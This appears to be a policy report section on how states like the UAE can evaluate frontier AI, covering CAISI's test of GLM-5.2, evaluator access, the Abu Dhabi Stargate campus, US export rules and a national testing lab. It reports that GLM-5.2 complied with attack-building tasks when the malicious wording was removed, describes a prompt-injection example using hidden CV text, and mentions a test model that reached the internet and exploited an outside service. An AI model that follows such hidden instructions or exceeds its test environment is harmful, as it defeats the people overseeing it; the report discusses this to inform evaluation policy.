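CAISI needed no agreement to test GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, because the model is *open-weight*, meaning that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, reports that the centre downloaded the weights from a public website and ran the model on cloud servers under its own control instead of using Z.ai's online service. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published and got matching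 scores. Small details affected the scores. Without an instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, for example, the model scored 5–10% lower on those tests.

The table gives some of the results, as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
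| Turning known software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

PortBench, CAISI's private test, shows a wide gap between the Chinese model and the American ones. A ministry that ran only the science questions, which are public and well known, would conclude that the models were level. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a CAISI software test that could not have leaked into the training data, it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

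To combine many tests into one scale, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, in this case from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it would solve that task about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before, and it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, in hacking ability.

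GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI set it ten practical tasks in building an attack without the malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI acknowledges that these results understate the risk, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has an obvious stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones, but others can check its work because the Chinese models' weights are public. In July the British institute reported that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 implies a gap of four months, which is within that range, so each result makes the other more credible.

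CAISI could assess a model trained in another country by a company with no obligations to it, but it could not make Z.ai change the model or recall the copies. For a host state, open models are mainly useful for learning. A new team can download one, repeat CAISI's published tests and check whether it gets the same results. Doing so builds some of the absorptive capacity the team will need to judge closed models later. The work takes far fewer chips than a training cluster has, and the team does not need anyone's permission.

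### How smaller institutes share the work

Ten other countries have set up bodies like the British one, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Few have resources comparable to Britain's, so they pool theirs through a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia was among its founding members.

The network's joint exercises let members try the same tests on the same models and compare their methods. A July 2025 exercise on AI agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Members also worked in different languages, and here a small institute can contribute language skills that Britain's institute cannot easily supply. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Korean or Arabic, and only a fluent speaker can tell whether the answer is useful. The members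 met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common good practice.

These exercises teach methods but do not necessarily bring access to unreleased models. The bilateral agreements differ on such access. The one Britain and the United States signed in April 2024 covered joint testing, staff exchanges and sharing access to models, and the two institutes went on to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI together before release. The British-Australian agreement of 25 May 2026 provides for collaboration on good evaluation practice and for sharing research findings, according to the summary in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Britain can share its own findings freely, but it would probably need a developer's consent to pass on access to an unreleased model. A host that signed an agreement like Australia's would learn a good deal about testing but might still be unable to test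 models before their public release.

Britain's institute also gives away much of its testing software. CAISI ran many of its GLM-5.2 tests with Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing program, and in June 2026 the British institute released more of its engineers' tools. It does not publish the details of its most dangerous tests, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon would also be useful to someone who wanted to make one. A newcomer can therefore download the software but must write the most important test questions itself or be trusted with existing ones.

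South Korea, another member, has gone further than Britain in law. Its AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. The government set the threshold for the Act's strictest safety duties at 10^26 operations of training compute. The developer of a model above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for handling accidents, and report these measures to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct them.

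The Korean duties apply where a model is used, so a developer cannot avoid them by training in another country. Their weakness is that the developer carries out the risk assessment. The ministry therefore needs people who can tell whether an assessment is thorough, and it can call on a safety institute for help. The penalties are also weak. A company that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A host state could easily copy Korea's threshold, but it would also need people who can assess the developers' reports.

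### Evaluators for hire

A state without its own evaluators may try to hire private ones. No register of them exists, but developers name perhaps a dozen or two in the safety documents they publish with their models. Most specialise. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete by itself. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive their users or developers. Irregular, an Israeli company, and Gray Swan, an American one, attack models and the systems around them. SecureBio works on biological risks. METR and Apollo have a few dozen staff each, so even one large government contract would take up much of their time.

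Evaluators have different sources of funding. METR is funded by donations and says that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models and computing credits. Irregular sells its services to the large AI companies and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. A commercial evaluator like Irregular would be the easiest for a host to hire, but it would hesitate to embarrass a developer that was also its customer. METR has less fee income to lose, but it still depends on developers for models to test.

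Even a wealthy host depends on the developer for access, because the developer holds the model and sets the terms. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends standard names for three levels of access. *Black-box* access is what a customer has, *white-box* access includes the weights, and *grey-box* access falls in between, for example when the evaluator can also read the model's private reasoning. At present nobody agrees on how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and RUSI found that some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had.

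Secrecy is another condition of access. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI showed it more than developers usually do, including confidential information under a non-disclosure agreement. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to approve the text. A host state that paid for a report on those terms would receive a version approved by the company under examination.

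A host could avoid some of this by appointing the evaluators under its own authority, as the European Union's AI Office can. It would write the level of access, the length of the test and the right to an unedited report into the developer's lease or licence before choosing an evaluator. It should also forbid the developer to retaliate by withholding future models from that evaluator, though this would be difficult to enforce against a company in San Francisco.

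A host state would also have to supervise the evaluators. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration during tests by Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service. Irregular is an experienced firm. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has published research with Irregular, had its own accident within weeks. If the same thing happened on a host's territory and under its contract, the victims would probably ask the government what safeguards it had required. The Emirates have their own testing laboratory, which might take on part of this supervision.

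*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected. If a newcomer to testing bought today's tests under a five-year contract, they would be obsolete well before the contract ended. It would do better to pay for researchers who can devise new tests, though even the British institute, with a three-year head start, finds such researchers hard to recruit.

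## The Abu Dhabi campus and the American rules that govern it

A host state that wants evaluators to examine a model must agree on terms with whoever controls the building, the chips and the weights. In Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati AI company G42 is building a campus mostly for American tenants, the US Commerce Department sets many of those terms. The department has specified precisely who may have the chips, but its published conditions include almost no requirements about what the models can do.

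### From one campus to scattered sites

On 15 May 2025, during a visit by Donald Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, and nuclear, solar and gas plants would power it. The two governments would tighten the checks on customers, and only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers could use the campus's chips.

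A week later G42 announced the first part of the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42 would build the 1 GW cluster, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), a statement on the Emirati president's website, the partners promised the first 200 MW in 2026. Emirati investors would also put money into data centres in the United States.

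Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, estimated that the campus's full 5 GW could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The National (2025) quotes him as calling the campus bigger than every other major AI project announced by then. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the full campus's power needs at a quarter of the country's current electricity demand. If so, the UAE now uses about 20 GW, and the campus's first 200 MW would add about 1%.

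War then disrupted the plan. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in early 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon was still reporting disrupted services in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

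*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites four people familiar with the plans who said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, mountain sites for military data, missile interceptors and jamming equipment. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review, so for now only anonymous sources have described the dispersal.

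In December 2026, Khazna, G42's data centre company, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW. The site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other equipment before customers rely on it, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The partners have roughly kept to their original schedule, although in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* the UAE Embassy promises 500 MW in 2026. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

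### Training models or running them

The UAE may not host frontier training at all, although the campus is large. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the two governments say the campus is meant to support "regional computation demand". The partners in Stargate UAE promised "low latency inferencing", which means running finished models with little delay. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes making ChatGPT available nationwide and serving users within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. None of these announcements mentions training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi.

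The emphasis on distance also suggests that the campus is meant for running models rather than training them. Light covers about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre, so a signal takes at least 32 milliseconds to reach a user 3,200 km (2,000 miles) away and return. The round trip between Texas and Abu Dhabi, some 13,000 km apart, takes about 130 milliseconds. The time saved hardly matters for a written answer that takes several seconds, though it helps in spoken conversation. Distance from users makes no difference to a training run, because the chips exchange data with each other and no customer is waiting.

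Stargate UAE could also be used for training, because Nvidia's GB300 systems can train models as well as run them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the Emirati deal could supply enough chips for the world's largest training cluster. It thought frontier development was more likely to move abroad if a single Gulf company, probably state-backed, received the chips than if several competitors shared them. At the size Epoch AI projects for early 2028, Stargate UAE would be useful for training if OpenAI ran short of computing capacity in the United States.

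Spreading the chips across different emirates would make a conventional training run harder, because the chips would need very fast links to combine their results. Serving customers from several sites is much easier, and so is training by trial and reward, in which most of the chips are running the model. OpenAI could run the trials in the UAE and update the weights in Texas. The UAE would then help train a frontier model without hosting anything an inspector would easily recognise as a training run.

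Public information suggests that the UAE is preparing mainly to run OpenAI's models, although the machines could also train them. This weakens the case that hosting gives the UAE a say in how companies make frontier models. A rule requiring notice of large training runs might never apply to the campus, and OpenAI will usually have tested a model before customers use it there. The UAE could still refuse to let an unsafe model run on its soil, but a country with no data centres could also stop a company from selling the model there.

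The distinction matters much less for the security of the weights. A data centre needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, so valuable weights will be in Abu Dhabi from the first day of service.

### Who controls what

The table sets out who controls each part of Stargate UAE and what the other parties can do about it.

| Part | Who controls it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity | Emirati authorities | American companies can build elsewhere |
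| Buildings | Khazna, part of G42 | Washington can press G42, which needs American chips |
| Chips | Probably G42 as owner, with OpenAI as user | The Commerce Department can refuse further shipments |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle | The UAE can inspect the site or cut its power |
| Models and weights | OpenAI | The UAE can restrict their use in the country |

American companies and officials control what the Abu Dhabi campus can do, although the Emirati side controls the parts that are hardest to move. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, nevertheless said at the launch that the project set "a new standard for digital sovereignty".

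Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42 and chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI. The state can therefore learn about the data centre either by using its public authority or by asking G42. The company probably knows more, but it has a large stake in keeping OpenAI as a tenant. A regulator that found fault with an OpenAI model would cause trouble for the national security adviser's business.

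### Permission to buy chips

Just before the Abu Dhabi announcement, the Trump administration abandoned the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had published in its last weeks. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* describes the rule as an attempt to govern exports of chips and model weights worldwide. The Trump administration instead made separate deals with individual countries. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that the UAE's preliminary agreement covered 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies in the UAE.

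The chips arrived slowly. In October 2025, after the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States in return, the United States approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, monitors compliance.

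G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary deal, but it was still a lot of computing power. At the speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier for these chips, 35,000 of them would perform

35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second.

The chips would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over three days and reach 10^26 in about 33. At Heim's ratio of roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, they would need about 70 MW, a third of the first phase's power capacity. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived.

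### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its American chips under a set of security rules that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, lists its elements as physical and cybersecurity protocols, regular audits, outside validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments". The stated purpose is to protect chips and technology from diversion and unauthorised access. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that the environment follows American standards such as NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of ways to protect an information system, including access controls, activity logs and plans for responding to a break-in. An auditor using it would learn whether an intruder could reach the model, but not whether the model could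 help somebody make a pathogen.

Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the security measures in G42's data centres. The company screens customers, staff and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there. It buys hardware only from Western countries. The computing equipment is physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so a hacker who breaks into a thermostat cannot reach the servers from there.

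G42 also records activity across its data centres in detail. Semafor reports that the company could tell from changes in computing load that a customer was building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. Of all the safeguards, this comes closest to oversight of AI development. An Emirati regulator could ask G42 to pass on the same alerts. It would then know of large training runs without building its own monitoring system, but would still have to find out what the models could do.

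In February 2026 G42 announced a further measure, a "common operating picture" that would show American officials who was using its chips. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a House committee that G42 had volunteered to use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. The National (2026) quotes him as saying that American policymakers could have "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using the clusters improperly. Elsewhere he spoke of tracking "every token" (a token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes). This is hard to take literally, because a log of every token would contain the full text of customers' conversations. A signed record of which customer ran which job on which chips seems more plausible.

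The system may not yet do even this. The UAE embassy describes it as a pilot, while the State Department's account of a March meeting, reported in Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), says G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it. It is also unclear how much of Stargate UAE the system would cover, because Helberg spoke of clusters that G42 owns and uses, whereas OpenAI will use this one.

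Semafor traces G42's secure systems to Emirati worries about the American Cloud Act of 2018, which can require American technology companies to hand over customers' data held abroad. G42 first built the systems partly to keep foreign governments from accessing data, but it now offers them to Washington as a means of monitoring.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department largely replaced individual licences for the UAE with a list of approved recipients. It also moved the country into one of the most trusted groups in its export regulations, citing the UAE's support in the war with Iran as one reason. Despite the new status, exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on the list, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

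Emirati government agencies are on it, including the armed forces, though state-owned companies do not qualify through them. So are eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Neither group has an expiry date. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are also on the list, but their authorisation expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply for approval again. (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give the deadline as 10 April, but the regulation gives 6 April both times.)

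Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The criteria are American national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's record of complying with the rules. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has not specified what an application should contain. The published criteria do not require applicants to show that they test their models or would let anyone else test them.

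The rule was controversial in Washington partly because the department also promised to look favourably on chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family. According to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on the commerce secretary to testify about it. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

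### Making G42 American

The department did not define what would make G42 a US company. It might require G42 to incorporate in the United States, to have a majority of American shareholders, or both. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, published a few days after the rule appeared, that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. In September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was in exploratory talks with investors about raising billions of dollars. A small sale would bring in money and American allies, but it might not satisfy the rule if Sheikh Tahnoon kept control.

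If G42 became a US company, the UAE would lose the one large participant on the site that answers mainly to Abu Dhabi. G42 is now Emirati, and the government can give it orders without conflicting with American law. As a US company, it would answer to both governments, as OpenAI and Oracle already do there, and could face the same conflicting orders. The UAE would keep its territorial powers and might keep many of G42's shares.

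If G42 stays Emirati, the deadline gives Washington a regular chance to renegotiate. After the deadline, installed chips would stay in place, but G42 would need new approval to add more. OpenAI and Oracle could still import chips for their own use, so the easiest way to expand the project might be for them to own more of the hardware. In either case, American companies would gain more control.

The UAE government's own place on the list has no such deadline and could help a regulator. Emirati agencies can import advanced chips without a licence, and a secure testing facility needs a few hundred chips at most. American restrictions on other uses still apply, but chip supply should not stop the UAE from testing open-weight models or preparing a room for testing closed ones.

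### What the conditions leave out

The published American conditions cover where the chips are, who uses them and how well G42 guards the site. None requires anybody to evaluate a model or share the results with the UAE. A partial exception is a 2024 agreement that accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. The UAE embassy says it sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI". The responsible AI standards could include testing, but the embassy gives no details, and the agreement is with Microsoft, whereas the models at Stargate UAE will be OpenAI's. The governments may also have agreed further terms in private, since much about the Gulf deals was undisclosed when they were announced.

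The gap is understandable because export controls exist to keep technology away from adversaries, and the officials who enforce them know about shell companies and smuggling, not about dangerous biology questions. CAISI, another part of the same department, already tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement, so an American official could fairly say that model safety belongs there. But the UAE has no published right to CAISI's results, so under this arrangement it depends on what OpenAI or the US government chooses to tell it.

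### Keeping the weights from the host

American critics have mostly worried that the UAE will gain too much access to the technology. G42 used to hold stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 of an allegation that G42 had supplied Huawei with technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 has since cut its Chinese ties, but Lawfare notes that the investments it gave up went to another fund that the UAE's national security adviser also controls, and that an Emirati government platform still used cloud services from the Chinese company Tencent in 2025.

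The critics fear that chips or weights could reach China through such connections. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports a related fear that Chinese customers could rent the computing power instead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails", according to The Cipher Brief. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer that companies which build abroad will probably find their model weights "significantly harder" to protect. His argument is strong because the host state controls the land, the police and the visas of everyone who works at the site. A foreign government that wanted the weights could pressure an engineer, and no encryption standard prevents that.

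This kind of protection also keeps out inspectors. How much the UAE would lose depends on what it wants to test. Black-box tests of a released model do not require the weights, and having a data centre nearby does not make them easier. To test a model before release, or with its filters off, the UAE would need special access from OpenAI. White-box tests, such as giving the model a little extra training to check for hidden abilities, require the weights or tightly controlled use of them. An inspector who can copy the weights is as dangerous to OpenAI as a thief, and each increase in access brings evaluators closer to what the critics want to keep from the UAE government.

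The conflict can be partly resolved because test results are much smaller than a model. Suppose OpenAI set up a sealed room in Abu Dhabi where Emirati evaluators could run any test they liked on a one-terabyte model, and the only cable out carried at most 10 megabytes a day. A day's scores and notes would fit easily, but copying the weights would take 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Compression might make the copying several times faster, but it would still take decades.

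A slow cable would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so security would also depend on who guarded the room. If Emirati officers did, Mahmood's objection would stand. If OpenAI did, the UAE would have to trust that the model in the room was the one OpenAI was selling, although a signed statement from a sealed processor might eventually prove this. A third option would be to put the room in the United States or Britain and let Emirati evaluators work there or log in remotely. This would address most of the security concerns. It would also show that evaluation depends on a right of access, which a state could negotiate without hosting any chips.

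The US government could close any of these routes at short notice. If an order like the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models covered OpenAI's models, it would bar an Emirati inspector from them in Abu Dhabi as well as in Washington.

The UAE and G42 defend the arrangement as a good bargain. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American chips, and Al Otaiba says of this choice, "We are not hedging." The embassy points to a long record of guarding sensitive American technology, including nuclear cooperation and the Emirati-backed chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which makes classified chips for the American military. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told TradeArabia that the shared infrastructure would "serve the needs of both nations". Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, answered critics of the July rule by saying it would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision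 to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

Much of this argument is persuasive. Without American trust the UAE would have far fewer advanced chips, and it expects those chips to bring jobs, investment and services for its ministries. Emirati officials also take part in the audits, which should teach them something about inspecting a large data centre. They present the UAE as a safe custodian of other people's technology, but they have not publicly asked for a right to judge that technology.

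The bargain is lopsided, as one of the embassy's own examples shows. At a facility in Abu Dhabi, American customs officers enforce American law and inspect travellers before they board. The common operating picture would similarly let American officials check on chips in the UAE, but no published arrangement would let Emirati officials examine an American model before it goes into service in Abu Dhabi. The UAE could have asked for that right in return for the land and power, and it may have another opportunity when G42's authorisation comes up for renewal in April.

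## The UAE's own AI regulator and testing laboratory

If the UAE negotiated a right to examine OpenAI's models, it would need staff to do it. In 2026 it set up two bodies that might employ them, a testing laboratory in May and a federal AI authority in June. So far both mainly support the use of AI inside the country, especially by the government. Neither has a published power to make a foreign developer do anything.

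### What Emirati law covers

In mid-2026 the UAE still had no general AI law. *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, a briefing by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, lists the laws that applied instead, including the Cybercrime Law, the Penal Code, data protection law and the Civil Transactions Law, which governs contracts and liability for harm. Apart from data protection, these laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. If a thief used a model to break into a bank, prosecutors could charge the thief and the bank might sue for damages, but no AI law required the developer to test the model first.

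In early December 2026 the government issued a federal decree-law on AI that covers only its own use of the technology. Federal bodies may now use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without waiting for changes to each separate law, but they stay responsible for the results (Al Amir, 2026, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*). An AI system may analyse a case and recommend a decision, but it may not exercise discretion that the law gives to officials. Each body must assess the risks before and during use, and tell people if AI played a substantial part in a decision with legal consequences for them.

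The law has a narrow scope, set out in Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026). It covers federal bodies and anyone to whom they entrust government work, and the Cabinet may extend it to some regulated professions. It excludes systems that only write text, analyse information or make suggestions, so it essentially governs agents, which can choose a course of action and carry it out with other software. It does not apply to AI use by private companies or in the free zones, which have some regulators of their own.

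OpenAI could therefore train a model in Abu Dhabi, or run one there for private customers, without any duty under this law. If it sold an agent to a government body, that body would have to assess the agent, which gives the government some leverage as a customer. But a ministry that issues work permits is unlikely to employ anyone who can test an agent, and may end up submitting the supplier's own documents as its assessment. The Cabinet has not yet issued the general controls under the law, and could use them to require an outside test.

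### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority

The federal authority announced on 14 June 2026 is the obvious body to set such a requirement. It reports directly to the Cabinet, and Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it takes over the work of the government's AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the UAE Data Office.

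The Authority will lead the national AI strategy, propose legislation, manage government data, and write standards for managing data and AI. Its compliance role covers "federal entities". The announcement gives no staff numbers and mentions no power to inspect a developer, demand a model or delay a release. Al Tamimi & Company thought it was unclear whether the Authority would have any power to make rules, supervise or enforce.

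The Authority's mandate also includes raising the digital economy's contribution to GDP. An official who wanted to delay an OpenAI product would have to persuade a chairman whose targets the product helps to meet. Many other governments also combine promotion and regulation in one department, but the Authority has no published safeguard, such as a separate safety board.

The Data Office's history is a reason for caution. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (44) of 2021* (2021) established the office, and a companion law on personal data took effect in January 2022. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) lists the office's powers to investigate complaints, audit companies that handle personal data, and impose significant fines. But Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that the office never became fully operational,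 and that by June 2026 the government had not issued the regulations needed to apply the data law.

For four and a half years, the UAE had a data protection regulator that held legal powers but barely existed in practice. Data protection is a much easier subject than frontier AI, with decades of foreign practice to copy. Morgan Lewis is optimistic that the new Authority will get data protection regulation working, because one body now holds the responsibilities. If it does, the Authority will gain its first experience of auditing private technology companies, which would help prepare it to audit an AI developer.

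### What the testing laboratory tests

The National AI Test and Validation Lab is further along. The UAE's Cyber Security Council, which sets national cybersecurity policy, announced it on 4 May 2026 with the American networking company Cisco and a local software company, Open Innovation AI. Open Innovation AI (2026) says the lab is already operational. The lab examines models, agents and applications, and those that pass receive a national certification mark.

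The lab tests models in six areas: robustness, resistance to attack, leaks of private data, integrity of the model files, the risks of letting an agent use other software, and compliance with Emirati rules. The attacks include *jailbreaks*, in which a user uses prompts to get a model to do something it should refuse, and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

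Suppose a health authority uses an agent to sort applications for medical licences. An applicant could add a line of white text to a CV, invisible to a human reader, instructing any AI system to mark the file as complete. To test for this, the lab could submit 1,000 doctored files and count how often the agent obeyed. If it never did, the testers could be 95% confident that the true failure rate for files like these was below about

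3 / 1,000 = 0.3%.

An agent that read 100,000 such files in a year might still obey up to 300 of them, and a clever attacker would try something not in the test. The result is still useful, and a program can produce it without human help because checking whether the agent marked the file is easy.

The lab's plans depend on such automation. Open Innovation AI's chief executive expects the lab to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of agents a year. At 100,000 a year, that is about 400 every working day. Britain's AI Security Institute took two years to test some 30 frontier models. It has people read what a model did before they trust its score, which nobody could do for 400 agents a day.

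The lab's standards are also mostly about security and good management. ISO 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible for what. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, and the OWASP lists describe common weaknesses in applications and agents built on language models. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a general guide from the American standards agency. Its companion document on generative AI lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks but contains no test questions or pass mark, so an organisation could follow all of this guidance without learning whether its model can help a beginner grow a virus.

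To find that out, the lab would need biologists, private test questions, a comparison group and preferably an unreleased model with its filters off. Open Innovation AI mentions none of these. The lab's clients are Emirati public bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, large industries such as finance and healthcare, and "UAE-based AI developers" who want to prove themselves before going to market. An Emirati developer could submit a model before release, but OpenAI would have little reason to, because the lab has no announced power to require it.

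OpenAI's models will probably still reach the lab indirectly, inside other companies' products. If a bank submits an agent built on one of them, the testers can question and attack the agent as a customer could. With an open-weight model, they can check the files by comparing their digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. OpenAI does not hand over the files of its closed models, so the testers would have to rely on the company to tell them which version was running. The version may also change after the bank receives its certificate.

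The lab is still useful. A country that plans to let agents handle medical licences needs to know whether a line of white text can fool those agents, and the British institute could not test every agent in every Emirati ministry. The lab also gives the UAE chips, testing software and staff whose job is to attack models. It could develop a small team to test for dangerous abilities, if the council recruited scientists for it and somebody obtained the access the team would need.

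### Whose tools the lab uses

The lab runs on Cisco networking equipment and Nvidia chips. Its automated attacks come from two commercial products, Cisco AI Defense and Open Innovation AI's OI AI Security. Companies seeking a certificate from the lab can also buy both products. A company that fails may reasonably conclude that the quickest way to pass is to buy protection from a firm that supplied the test.

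Cisco has a further interest because it is a partner in Stargate UAE. It is also working with G42 on another cluster, for which Cisco (2025) names AMD as the chip supplier. MEA Tech Watch's *Cisco and G42 Strengthen US–UAE Partnership to Build Secure AI Infrastructure* (2025) places that cluster inside the Regulated Technology Environment, G42's own security regime. How much these interests matter depends on the test, since Cisco has no obvious reason to hide a dangerous ability in an OpenAI model but would have a reason to hide security flaws if the lab examined a data centre full of Cisco equipment.

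The council governs the lab, so it can limit the problem by choosing the tests itself and running some of them with other software, such as the British institute's free program. But the council's staff would need enough expertise to notice gaps in a supplier's tests. Nobody has published how many of the lab's staff work for the council and how many for the companies.

### Where local evaluators might come from

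The UAE has more home-grown expertise than most countries of its size. Much of it is at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government founded in Abu Dhabi in 2019. In December 2025 the university's researchers released K2-V2, a language model with 70 billion weights that they had trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run needed about

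6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations.

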